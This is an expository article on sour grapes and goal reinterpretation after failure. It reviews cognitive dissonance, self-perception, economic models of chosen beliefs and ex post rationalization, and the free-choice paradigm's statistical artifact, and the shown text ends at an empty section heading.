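# Sour grapes, cognitive dissonance and the motivated reinterpretation of goals

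## What it means to reinterpret a goal

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox jumps several times at a bunch of grapes on a high branch, misses each time, and walks away saying that the grapes are sour. An 1867 English text of the fable, *The Fox and the Grapes*, ends with the moral "It is easy to despise what you cannot get." The expression "sour grapes" comes from this story and means valuing something less because it is out of reach.

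People who miss what they wanted sometimes decide that something they did achieve was the real aim, a response the fable leaves out. This is goal reinterpretation, in which a person changes what she takes a goal to be, or what counts as reaching it, while treating it as the same goal.

The fox's remark can be read as a change of belief or a change of desire. In Adam McCune's literal translation of the Latin verse of Phaedrus, the fox says, "They are not yet ripe; I do not want to eat sour grapes." The first half is a claim about the fruit and the second is a statement of taste. Nothing suggests that the fox ever liked sour grapes, so its taste may have stayed the same while its belief about this bunch changed. Richard Holton draws the same distinction in a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which made "adaptive preference" the standard term for a desire that has adjusted to what a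 person can get. Holton notes that the grapes are not in fact sour, so the fox is making a mistake. It would not have been mistaken if it had simply stopped wanting them.

### What a person can change after falling short

A goal is a result that a person wants and is willing to work for. Its value is how much she cares about it compared with other things. Its standard of success is the measure and threshold she uses to judge whether she has reached it.

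Suppose a student wants to do very well in chemistry. She measures this by her mark in the final exam, and her threshold is 80 out of 100. She cares a good deal about this goal, but she gets 62.

Missing a target of this kind is usually unpleasant. In *Goal Missed, Self Hit*, people who failed a high, specific goal reported a worse mood than people who reached one, with averages of 3.78 and 4.46, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People who got no feedback showed much the same pattern as those who failed, so part of the gap may come from success improving people's mood.

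The student can respond by changing any of several things.

| What changes | What she does or says | Relation to goal reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort or method | She finds a tutor and takes the exam again | None; the goal and its standard stay as they were |
| Value of the mark | "Marks aren't worth much anyway" | Related: this is sour grapes |
| Reading of the goal | "What I really wanted was to learn" | Reinterpretation |
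| Threshold | "Anything over 60 counts as doing very well" | Reinterpretation |
| Belief about how well it went | "The marking was harsh, and my answers were worth 80" | Related: she misjudges the result and keeps the standard |
| Commitment | "I didn't get the mark I wanted, and I'm giving up chemistry" | Related: this is goal disengagement |

After sour grapes, the student still counts the exam as a failure but minds it less, whereas after reinterpreting her goal, she counts it as a success. In goal disengagement, she admits the failure and openly withdraws her effort and commitment without redefining the goal.

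A student who says "I missed 80, so next year I will aim for 65" has lowered her threshold, but she acknowledges that she missed the old goal and has set a new one. If she instead applies the lower figure to the exam she has already taken, and concludes that she did very well, she has reinterpreted the old goal. A goal such as "do very well in chemistry" is easier to reinterpret than "get 80 in the June exam", which leaves hardly any room for different readings.

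Psychologists who study blocked goals use a similar list of responses. *Predicting subsequent task performance from goal motivation and goal failure* gives one version, with the predicted consequences of each response. People who stop trying but stay committed to the goal are likely to feel distress and helplessness. People who find another path, form a new goal or scale the old one back may do well. Those who drop a goal without replacing it risk aimlessness and loneliness. Changing a goal after failure is therefore often sensible.

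The reading "I really wanted to learn" is the hardest to judge, because goals usually serve other goals. In a study from *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, experimenters gave people a goal they could not reach and an alternative task that served the same higher-level goal. They recorded whether each person persisted in vain, stopped, or stopped and took up the alternative. Someone who takes up the alternative keeps her original purpose. If the chemistry student wanted the mark because it would show that she had learned the subject, then falling back on learning is a return to her earlier purpose. If she wanted it to impress a graduate school, and learning came into it only after the results, she has replaced the old goal with a new one under the same name. What she said and did before the exam might show which of these happened, but what she says in June cannot settle it.

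### Cognitive dissonance

The best-known explanation for such changes is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs, attitudes or actions conflict, and they try to reduce it.

The theory deals with pairs of "cognitions", which are things a person knows or believes about the world, herself or her own behaviour, including her opinions and wants. Two cognitions may be unrelated. They are consonant if one follows from the other, and dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "I am good at chemistry and worked hard all year" and "I got 62" are dissonant for the student, since the first would lead her to expect a high mark.

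"Follows" is meant psychologically here, so it depends on what the person expects. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, gave the example of a man who stands in the rain and does not get wet, which nearly everyone would find dissonant. Reactions to failure vary more, because a self-confident person expects to succeed, while a person with a low opinion of himself may expect to fail. The same score of 62 could therefore produce dissonance in one student and none in another.

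The amount of dissonance depends on how important the cognitions are and on how many of the relevant ones conflict. The 1957 theory describes it as a weighted proportion, which one can write as

dissonance = (total weight of dissonant relations) ÷ (total weight of all relevant relations),

where the weight of each relation is its importance to the person. Relations that have no bearing on the matter drop out of both totals.

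Cognitive dissonance theory starts from the assumption that a conflict between two beliefs is unpleasant. Festinger argued that dissonance drives a person to change opinions or behaviour, just as hunger drives a person to eat. He added that hunger is usually easier to reduce, because people can nearly always find something to eat. They may have no way to change the beliefs or actions that conflict, so dissonance can last a long time.

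A person can reduce dissonance in three main ways, by changing one of the conflicting cognitions, adding new ones that fit, or making the conflict less important. Suppose the student's dissonant relations have a total weight of 6 and her consonant ones a total weight of 4, so the dissonant share of the total is 0.6. She then recalls how much more chemistry she understands than a year ago, which adds a consonant relation of weight 5. The dissonant share falls to 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4, although her mark is still 62 and she still thinks she is able. If she instead decides that marks matter half as much as she thought, the dissonant weight falls to 3 and its share to 3 ÷ 7, about 0.43.

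Which cognition a person changes depends on how resistant each one is to change. Facts that a person meets every day are highly resistant, and so are beliefs that support many others. The student's 62 is on her record, so she cannot easily believe that she got an 82, and many of her other beliefs depend on her view of herself as a capable person. Her idea of what she wanted from the course is much vaguer, few other people know what it was, and no document contradicts a new version. If the theory is right, this idea is the one she is most likely to change.

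The theory predicts sour grapes only under some conditions. Festinger pointed out that people also long for what they cannot have, and asked when each reaction occurs. He answered that when people resist a temptation for a strong reason, they feel little conflict and the thing keeps its appeal. When their reason is weak, they have gone without something attractive for no good cause, and they can reduce the conflict by deciding that it was not so attractive.

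Elliot Aronson and James Carlsmith had children aged about four rank five toys, and then kept each child from playing with the one ranked second. The experimenter gave some children a mild threat, gave others a severe one, and for the rest took the toy out of the room. After the mild threat, more children lowered their opinion of the toy than raised it. After the severe threat or the removal, more raised their opinion than lowered it.

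This result fits poorly with the common use of the fable to illustrate dissonance. A fox that cannot reach the grapes has an excellent reason for going without them, so on this account it should want them as much as before or more. Dissonance can explain the fox's remark only if there is some further conflict, such as one between the miss and the fox's opinion of its own jumping. The same is true of the student, who failed to get a top mark rather than resisting one. Her conflict has to come from her confidence or from the year of work, and the theory then predicts that a confident student will reinterpret her goal more than one who expected to do badly. Other psychologists have explained the same effects without any drive to reduce dissonance.

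### Telling motivated change from learning

A student who changes her aim after a bad result may simply have learned something. *Preference Discovery* (2018) questions economists' assumption that people automatically know their own preferences. In its model, people learn some of their tastes through experience but never discover others, because trying a new thing means giving up something else. Over a year of chemistry, the student may have found that she enjoys working out why a reaction happens and dislikes preparing for exams. If so, she would probably have come to the same view with a mark of 85.

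Motivated change is a change of aim or belief that comes from the wish to avoid a failure or conflict, not from new information about what is worth having. A low mark does give a student information, but mostly about what she can achieve and what it would take, which may be a reason to study differently or to give up. She learns little from it about what a top mark is worth to someone who has one. Colburn (2011) draws a similar distinction in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, where adaptive preferences are explained by a person's belief that certain options are unavailable and not by the qualities of those options.

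Colburn also argues that the person is necessarily unaware of this explanation. A student who thinks "top marks are beyond me, so I will teach myself to care about understanding" knows why her wants are changing. Philosophers call this character planning, and many see nothing wrong with it. A student who has reinterpreted her goal gives other reasons, perhaps that exams reward memory or that employers ignore marks. Such reasons, which a person finds after an outcome and which make it look chosen or good, are rationalizations, though some may also be true.

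An observer cannot see the motive directly, but three signs help: the timing of the change, its direction, and whether it reverses.

A motivated change of goal should come after the person fails or expects to fail. If the student told friends in October that she cared more about understanding than about marks, her June result didn't give her that goal. Timing alone is weak evidence, since people may also change their goals because of what they learn from failing. The evidence is much stronger when two groups have the same course and the same experience, differ only in the results they receive, and only those with bad results change their aims.

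Learning can move a person's aims in any direction, including towards things she does badly, whereas motivated change moves them towards what she has already achieved. Suppose the student did badly in the exam and well in the laboratory, and now says that laboratory skill was the point of the course, while a classmate with the opposite results says that only the exam tests real understanding. Either could be right, and people do tend to enjoy what they are good at. But if many students each decide that the real aim was whatever they did well, learning is a poor explanation. The positive side of this pattern has an old name, the "sweet lemon", which *Research on Consumer Purchasing Channel Choice Based on Product Tolerance* describes as an extension of sour grapes in which people find what they already have remarkably satisfying.

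The third sign appears when the goal comes back within reach. Say the university offers a second exam and the student's tutor thinks she could get 80. If she had devalued the goal only because she could not reach it, she should now value it more again. If she had learned something about her own tastes, her view would normally stay the same. But habits also last, and a student who has spent two years telling people that marks are unimportant may go on believing it, whatever her original reason for saying so. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence for motivated change than the lack of one is against it.

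### Changed words and changed wants

A reversal can also mean that the student wanted the top mark all along and only said otherwise. The moral in Phaedrus concerns people who, in McCune's translation, "lighten with words what they are not able to do". Disparaging the prize may save a person's pride or reputation without weakening their wish for it. Ratings and interviews record what people say, so a researcher has to look at what people will choose or work for to find out whether their wants have changed.

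Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, studied 66 hungry volunteers. The volunteers rated how much they liked various foods, then decided for each food whether to squeeze a handgrip to a set force to win it. Some of the targets were beyond their strength. They then rated the foods again, repeated the squeezing task and rated the foods a third time. Ratings rose for foods they had chosen to try for, relative to those they had declined. Among the foods they tried for, ratings also rose for those they won relative to those they failed to win, though this effect was about half as large.

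Vinckier and colleagues compared several statistical models to test whether past attempts changed how much people wanted a snack or only how they rated it. In one model, liking never changed and the ratings were just noisy. In others, past attempts shifted only later ratings. In the last, they shifted an underlying value that also governed what people would choose and how hard they would squeeze the next time. The last model did best, with a 98 per cent probability of being the most common pattern among the participants, but the researchers estimated that it best described only about half of them. Failing to win a snack seems to have made these people want it slightly less as well as rate it lower.

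## Theories of why aims shift towards what is attainable

Psychologists and economists have offered four main explanations that fit the finding that hungry people who failed to win a snack wanted it slightly less afterwards. People may be relieving discomfort, inferring what they want from their own behaviour, partly choosing what to believe or want because it benefits them, or learning something useful from what they did. All four could lead the chemistry student to say that she really wanted to learn, so telling them apart requires cases in which their predictions differ.

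### Relieving discomfort

According to cognitive dissonance theory, the student changes her aims to relieve the discomfort of conflicting beliefs. If she never felt that discomfort, or attributed it to something else, such as a pill she had just taken, she should have no reason to change her aims. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) cites several kinds of evidence that dissonance is unpleasant, including self-reports, physiological measurements and brain scans.

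Two later versions of the theory fit cases of failure better than Festinger's does. Elliot Aronson proposed in 1968 that dissonance is strongest when people's actions conflict with their idea of themselves. Claude Steele argued in 1988 that the discomfort comes from a threat to a person's self-worth. If Steele is right, the student could feel better by thinking about something else she is proud of, such as her violin playing, and would then have less need to decide that marks were never her aim. In Festinger's version, thinking about the violin should make little difference because it has no bearing on the exam.

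In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones suggest that the discomfort motivates people to resolve conflicts between their beliefs so that they can act. Conflicting beliefs pull a person towards different actions, so she hesitates. Bringing them into line lets her pursue one course of action, which can help even if her new beliefs are false. She protects whatever she is most committed to and adjusts the rest. On this account, a student who has already signed up for a second year of laboratory work should shift her aims towards it more than a student with the same results who has not yet decided.

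### Inferring aims from behaviour

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation for the findings that dissonance theorists relied on. According to his self-perception theory, people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour. They learn about their own attitudes much as they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour and its circumstances.

According to Bem's self-perception theory, a person notices what she did and whether anything obvious made her do it, then concludes that she has the attitude that would best explain it. For example, people who write an essay against their own opinion without being paid tend to report afterwards that they agree with it more than they did before. People who are paid change less. Bem argues that the money already explains why they wrote the essay, so they have no need to suppose that they believed it.

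The student might notice that she spent many evenings reading about why reactions happen and very few on past papers, and conclude that she must have cared more about understanding than about marks. She doesn't need to feel bad about the exam to reach this conclusion.

If self-perception is at work, an onlooker who knew how the student had spent her year should reach the same conclusion as she does. The student should also reach that conclusion if she had spent the year in the same way and got 85. The mark matters only as a further clue about her behaviour, for instance if it suggests that she did not try. Self-perception therefore does not explain well why people who worked in the same way, and know it, adopt different aims after receiving different results.

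Bem also held that people change only their view of their attitudes, not anything underlying it. Cushman objects that people are more likely to choose an item after choosing it once, which suggests that their preferences themselves have changed. But someone may also choose an item again because she merely believes that she likes it, which makes this evidence less decisive.

Many researchers now think that both theories are right, but about different situations. According to the Harmon-Joneses, self-perception is usually taken to apply when people have no firm view to begin with, and dissonance when they act against a view they hold strongly. A student who drifted into chemistry with no particular ambition may infer one from her habits, but a student who has wanted a top mark since she was twelve already knows her goal, so something other than self-perception must explain why she revises it.

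### Choosing what to believe and want

Economists usually assume that people have fixed tastes and form beliefs from evidence. In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens instead supposed that people have some choice over what they believe. Their main example was dangerous jobs. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarises it, workers take such jobs for the higher wages. They then persuade themselves that the work is safe, because believing otherwise is uncomfortable, and so they do not buy safety equipment. The false belief gives them peace of mind but leads to a worse decision later.

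Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, showed that this idea implies that harsher punishment can increase crime. Suppose a crime is worth 50 units of satisfaction to a person, and the police would ordinarily catch her one time in ten. She feels comfortable staying honest only if honesty seems better than the crime by at least 100 units. If the margin is smaller, she can either put up with the discomfort, which lowers her satisfaction by 10 units, or persuade herself that the crime is worth less than it is. Later she gets an opportunity to commit the crime with a lower chance of capture, between zero and one in ten, and she acts on what she now believes the crime is worth.

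| Severity of punishment, in units | What she does on an ordinary day | Her belief about the crime's value | Chance that she commits the crime when the opportunity comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 593 | Commits the crime | Too high | 100% |
| 593 to 1,043 | Stays honest and feels uncomfortable | Accurate | Falls from 84% to 48% |
| 1,043 to 1,500 | Stays honest and feels comfortable | Too low | Rises from 4% to about 33% |
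| Above 1,500 | Stays honest and feels comfortable | Accurate | Falls slowly from about 33% |

At a severity of 1,043, the expected punishment on an ordinary day is about 104 units. To get her margin of 100, she has to believe that the crime is worth only about 4, and with that belief she will turn down nearly every opportunity. At 1,500 the expected punishment is 150, so she can believe the truth and still have her margin. Only the threat now deters her, and she has no private reason to stay honest if it weakens. In this example the severity has to exceed 12,500 before crime falls below 4 per cent again.

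Dissonance theory also predicts that a strong outside reason leaves people with less to justify. Dickens adds that people weigh the comfort of a false belief against the mistakes it will cause. Between 593 and 1,043, the opportunities a person would lose by undervaluing the crime outweigh the 10 units of discomfort, so she keeps the accurate belief. If this is right, people should distort their beliefs and aims less when the distortion would harm them more. Dickens accepted that the reaction is unconscious and considered the case where people cannot hold it back even when it harms them. They would then distort their beliefs over a wider range of punishments, and harsher punishment may also increase crime over a wider range.

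The same reasoning applies to a person who changes how much she cares about each of her goals. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a study. A student scores 0.3 on marks and 0.8 on learning. She puts a weight of w on marks and 1 − w on learning, so her satisfaction is

0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.5w.

She starts out caring mostly about marks, with w = 0.9, and her satisfaction is 0.35. Moving weight from marks to learning would raise it, but people find it hard to change their minds about what matters, so suppose the difficulty of a shift of x cancels x² of the gain. Her net gain is then 0.5x − x², which is greatest when x = 0.25. Her weight on marks drops to 0.65 and her satisfaction rises by 0.125 to 0.475. The difficulty cancels half of that rise, leaving a net gain of 0.0625.

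Neither her marks nor her learning has improved, and by her original weights her satisfaction is still 0.35.

The student's best shift in this example is half the gap between her two scores, provided she has that much weight to move. A student who scored 0.3 on both marks and learning would gain nothing by changing her weights, however disappointed she was. One who scored 0.8 on marks and 0.3 on learning would shift weight towards marks. This matches one of the signs of motivated change, that people's aims move towards what they have already done well.

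The new weights also affect what the student does next. Suppose next term she can raise either her marks by 0.1 or her learning by 0.3. With her original weights, the marks are worth 0.09 to her and the learning 0.03, so she would work for marks. With the new weights, they are worth 0.065 and 0.105, so she works on learning. By her original weights, this choice is worth 0.06 less than working for marks.

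Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, allow for this effect on later decisions. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A trait they name "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight a person gives to her present worldview, and how much to the one she expects to have, when she thinks about future outcomes. An online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues includes a simple version of the choice. A person whose worldview is α picks a new one, α′, anywhere between 0 and 1, and then takes the action z that is best according to α′. She picks α′ to maximize

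(1 − λ) × U(α′, z) + λ × U(α, z),

where U is the value of the outcome as each worldview judges it and λ is the weight on her present worldview. The best choice is always 0 or 1, except that a person who starts exactly at a certain threshold could pick either. Someone who starts below the threshold goes all the way to 0, and someone who starts above it goes all the way to 1. Two people with nearly the same outlook can therefore end up at opposite extremes, which the other theories give no particular reason to expect.

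The student's results are already in, so under this formula they score 0.35 by her old worldview whatever she now decides to care about. That score gives her no reason to keep her old aims, and if changing her mind carried no penalty, she would stop caring about marks altogether and score her results at 0.8. Her old aims restrain her only if the new ones would lead her to act differently.

### Regret and the need for a plausible reason

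People may also change their tastes so that a past decision looks right. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model a person who makes one choice, learns how things have turned out, and then makes a second choice. When she makes the second choice, she also adopts a "rationale", which is a set of tastes or beliefs that she could plausibly hold. She maximizes

(1 − γ) × (value by her real tastes) + γ × (value by the rationale − the most she could have got by the rationale).

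The bracket after γ measures regret. It is zero if the rationale makes everything she did look like the best possible course, and negative otherwise. The number γ is how much she cares about having been right.

In their main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, but there is a snowstorm on the day. The game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the snow is as bad for him as losing $200. If he goes, his payoff is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. If he stays home, he loses only the ticket price, so his payoff is −100. Given his real tastes, he should stay home.

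But if Bob stays at home, he would have done better not to buy the ticket, however he comes to feel about basketball. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth 300 or more to him, which would make both buying the ticket and driving through the snow correct. His regret is then zero and his total is (1 − γ) × (−120), which is better than −100 whenever γ is above one sixth. At γ = 0.25, for example, going is worth −90.

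In this model, people adjust their tastes only to defend something they chose. If someone gave Bob the ticket and he lost $100 on an unexpected heating bill, he would stay at home. Similarly, a student who chose chemistry over history, and would have done much better in history, should feel more need to reinterpret her goal than an equally disappointed student whose school made her take chemistry. Eyster and colleagues cite a study of company takeovers that fits this pattern. When an acquisition cost more than expected, the company became less willing to sell it, but this effect was much smaller once the chief executive who had made the deal was gone.

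Options a person turned down also affect what they do later. Suppose Bob could have bought a season ticket and did not. He now has to justify passing it up, which is easier if he likes basketball less, and so he becomes less likely to drive through the snow. In standard economic models, options that are no longer available make no difference to what people do next.

Eyster and colleagues point out that the same equations describe an employee who can partly persuade her boss about how to judge her past performance. The rationales are then the standards the boss would accept, and γ is the employee's degree of influence. Even if she has no regrets, she gains by arguing for whatever standard makes her earlier decisions look good and by making further decisions that fit it.

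The predictions depend on which rationales count as plausible. If Bob could convince himself that he was indifferent to everything, he would never regret anything and would have no reason to go out in the snow. Eyster and colleagues suggest allowing only tastes that some people act on when they know all the facts. Some fans would knowingly pay $100 to see a game in a snowstorm, but hardly anyone would pay $100 to eat the ticket, so Bob cannot tell himself that he bought it for that.

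Ziva Kunda described a similar limit in her 1990 review of research on motivated reasoning, in which a person's wish for a particular conclusion steers their reasoning. She argued that people try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they reach it only if they can find good enough reasons. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel draw on this idea in their commentary on Cushman. They imagine a woman, Dana, whose newspaper seller mistakenly gives her $20 in change when he owes her $1. Dana tells herself that a man who cannot count should not be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, and she keeps the money. Without some such excuse, she might have given it back.

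The chemistry student is under the same constraint. She could tell herself that she really wanted to learn, since many people take courses for that reason and she can probably remember some evidence for it. Telling herself that she really wanted to get 62 would also turn her result into a success, but she could not believe it.

### Learning from what one did

None of these accounts explains why people would rationalize at all. A person who wanted the cookies in the kitchen but went to the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that she never wanted cookies. Cushman argues that rationalization is useful because behaviour can come from instinct, habit and social norms as well as from reasoning or mistakes. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these instincts, habits and norms, so they often lead people to act sensibly without having a reason in mind.

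In Cushman's account, a person first acts from one of these sources. She then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable, given what else she knows, and adopts them for use in later reasoning. An infant who pulls back from a drop by instinct may conclude that heights are dangerous. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. The belief did not cause the infant to pull back, but it is true and will help in situations where the instinct does not.

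People can acquire goals in the same way. A tennis player may rush to the net after serving because that habit has won her points. When she asks herself why she does it, she decides that she was trying to exploit her opponent's poor position. She did not have this aim when she ran, but now that she has it she can plan for it.

Bem thought that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Cushman agrees, but thinks they also acquire new desires that actually guide them. Cushman also predicts that people will ignore behaviour they can dismiss as a misfire. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake, for example, will probably not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite when the misfire is embarrassing, because those are the misfires people most want to justify.

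Cushman's theory therefore explains some changes of aim better than others. If the student kept choosing chemistry puzzles over exam practice all year, that habit may contain information about what she finds worthwhile, and "I wanted to learn" may be a good guide to what she should do next. But a low mark is an outcome, not something she did by habit or instinct. A student who practised past papers every night and then decides after a low mark that she wanted to learn is not drawing on her behaviour.

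Several commentators, including Tom Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubted that rationalization happens often enough to be so useful. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer noted that in one of Cushman's main examples, people who wrongly believed they had chosen a holiday destination raised their rating of it by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. They also challenged his use of food taboos in Fiji, where pregnant women avoid certain toxic fish. Cushman had written that most of the women simply follow the norm, but in interviews most said the fish could harm their babies.

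Cushman conceded that the laboratory effects are usually small, but replied that experimenters deliberately arrange choices that carry no information, so a sensible person should learn little from them. Someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece, and cannot say why, has more to learn. This may explain why the effects are small in experiments, but it does not show that they are larger elsewhere, which Cushman left to future research.

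Ellis and Schwitzgebel thought he had described an unusual kind of rationalization. In the usual kind, they argued, self-interest leads a person to a conclusion, and she then looks for reasons that hide its influence. If someone refutes her reasons, she finds new ones and keeps the conclusion. Jason D'Cruz added that people who do this can defeat their own purposes. He gave the example of a scientist who decides that her critics cannot understand her ideas and so continues a research programme that does not work.

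In his reply, Cushman accepted a distinction between "self-serving" rationalization, which generally makes reasoning worse, and the "self-benefitting" kind he had in mind. He allowed that a single mental process might produce both. A student who changes her aims after a bad result may be doing either, and one way to check is to look for the behaviour that Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe. If her friends convince her that she learned very little chemistry, and she then says that the real point was to meet people, her stated reasons were probably not what moved her.

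Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputation with others. They cite experiments in which people rationalized less when their actions were private. They also mention a study in which having to justify their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what people around them would approve of. Altay and Mercier think that people stick to the reasons they have given because others would hold it against them if they did not. On this view, a student who tells nobody about her mark should have little reason to change her account of what she wanted.

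P. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Sarnecka objected that rationalization sometimes improves people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. Cushman agreed that rationalization has social uses. For example, people who act consistently on stated reasons are easier to cooperate with and can pass on what they know. He thought some of these uses, such as keeping a group together, probably explain self-serving rationalization.

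Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg questioned whether habits and norms are a good source of information in modern life. A person who drives to work every day gets constant feedback, so her driving habits are probably sound. But she saves for retirement only once. If she copies older colleagues who had better pensions, she may rationalize saving too little and not discover the mistake for decades. The Weinbergs also classed choosing an education as a rare and costly decision. A student who decides in June that learning was what she wanted may wait years for any evidence of whether she was right.

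## Experiments on how choosing changes liking

Dissonance theorists have long relied on an experiment called the free-choice design. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had people rate a set of household goods, choose between two of them, and then rate everything again. If choosing creates dissonance, people should end up liking the chosen item more and the rejected item less than before. Psychologists call this pattern the spreading of alternatives and measure it by adding the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's.

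Brehm, whose thesis adviser was Festinger, told 225 women students that they were helping manufacturers with consumer research. Each woman rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment she could keep one of two products. Brehm said a schedule had picked the pair at random, but he had picked it based on her ratings. He boxed up her choice and put it with her belongings. She then read short reports on the good and bad points of four of the products and rated all eight again. For about half the women, these four included the two products they had chosen between.

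Some women chose between products they had first rated about one point apart, and others between products they had first rated about two and a half points apart. Dissonance theory predicts more spreading after a close choice, because the woman gives up a product she likes nearly as much as the one she chose.

| Average spread, in points on the 8-point scale | Close choice | Easier choice |
|---|---|---|
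| Reports covered other products | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Reports covered the two products | 0.79 | 0.11 |

Close choices produced more spreading in both rows, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. Another 30 women were given a product without choosing it, and their liking for it did not increase, so ownership alone does not explain the result.

Brehm also noticed that some pairs were similar, such as a toaster and a coffee-maker. Women who faced a close choice between similar products were more likely to say they had felt torn, but their ratings of the two products moved apart less often. He concluded that people change their ratings because of what they have given up, not because choosing is hard. Only 11 women made such a choice, so the evidence is weak.

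### How liking can seem to change when it has not

For five decades psychologists repeated Brehm's experiment and found the same spreading. Chen and Risen then showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the design produces spreading even if nobody's liking changes.

Suppose a woman rates each of two posters 7 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise and she actually likes one at 7.5 and the other at 6.5. When she has to choose, she takes the one she likes better. When she rates them again she makes new errors, but on average she will give them 7.5 and 6.5. The chosen poster's rating has then risen by half a point and the rejected one's has fallen by the same amount. That is a spread of 1 point, although she likes both posters as much as she did at the start.

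If she had never chosen, her ratings would have moved in the same way, but a researcher would not have known which poster to expect to rise. Across many people and pairs, the rises and falls would have cancelled out. Her choice supplies the missing information, and it does not have to be perfectly reliable. If she picks the better poster only 80 per cent of the time, the average spread is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

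The spread disappears only if she chooses at random.

Chen and Risen proved that this happens whenever people's ratings reflect their liking imperfectly and their choices reflect it at least a little. Brehm had corrected for the tendency of high and low ratings to move back towards the average, but he applied the same correction to all items with the same first rating, whether or not the woman went on to choose them. He also left out 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He checked that leaving them out did not create his result, and reported that their ratings had also moved, if anything, towards what they chose. On Chen and Risen's account, one would expect that movement if these women's first ratings had been a little wrong.

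To test the argument, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and half chose after it, when the choice could no longer affect their rankings. The spread was 2.20 ranks for students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

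The results for the 40 students who chose at the end show the artifact clearly. For the 29 who picked the print they had ranked 7th, the gap between the two prints had grown from 2 ranks to 3.14 before choosing. For the 11 who picked the print they had ranked 9th, that print was already 1.36 ranks ahead of the other. Across all 40, the average gap was about 1.9 ranks in favour of the print first ranked 7th, almost the same as at the beginning, so a large spread appears only when a researcher sorts the students by what they chose.

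The students in this experiment made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters, so they may have had little to justify. Chen and Risen therefore ran a second experiment with 100 students who expected to receive the print they chose. This time the spread was 1.94 ranks for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose at the end. The one-rank difference may be an effect of choosing, but it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

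A similar problem affected a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who seemed to like three stickers equally chose one of two, and then chose between the rejected sticker and the third. Children took the rejected sticker 37 per cent of the time, which the researchers compared with an expected 50 per cent. But suppose a child rejects sticker B because she already prefers sticker A. She could rank the three stickers as ABC, ACB or CAB, and she prefers B to C only in the first. If the three orders are equally likely, she should take B about a third of the time without having changed her mind.

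### Removing the artifact

In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times. Each time, ten simulated people rated 80 items, chose between pairs and rated the items again. Each item had a fixed true value, to which the program added random error. When two paired items had the same first rating, their second ratings spread apart. Pairs with first ratings more than two points apart hardly spread any further, because those ratings already showed which item was better.

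When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from the rejected item losing value, and when both were unattractive, most came from the chosen item gaining value. Dissonance theory predicts all of these patterns, since people should feel most uneasy about giving up something good or accepting something bad, but they are evidence for dissonance only if researchers have first removed the artifact.

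Izuma and Murayama also found that the size of the artifact depends on how carelessly people rate and choose. If one group in an experiment is more distracted than another, the two groups may differ in spreading without differing in dissonance. This makes many studies that compared cultures, personalities or kinds of choice harder to interpret. The artifact may also explain why people with amnesia showed spreading after choices they could not remember. Chen and Risen's experiments also found spreading without memory of a choice, in students who ranked the prints twice before choosing.

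One remedy, which Chen and Risen used, is to subtract the spread among people who choose last from the spread among people who choose in between. Another is to make sure the choice carries no information about what people like. Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would flash very briefly on a screen, but the screen actually showed nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

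Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) used a similar method with children and monkeys and again found an effect of choosing. Izuma and Murayama were not convinced by how the study measured this effect. The children's second choice was also blind, so it could not show what they preferred. The monkeys made ten further choices, any of which might have changed their preferences again.

Johansson et al. (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had picked. When participants chose again, they more often picked the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. This is strong evidence that beliefs about a past choice can affect liking, because Chen and Risen's artifact would have lowered the ratings of rejected faces.

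Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary). Izuma and Murayama pooled four experiments that dealt with the artifact and got d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that mostly had not. After many more corrected experiments, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and estimated d at 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that journals' preference for positive results explained the effect. Choosing does seem to change liking, but only about two-thirds as much as the older studies suggested.

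### A test with lotteries

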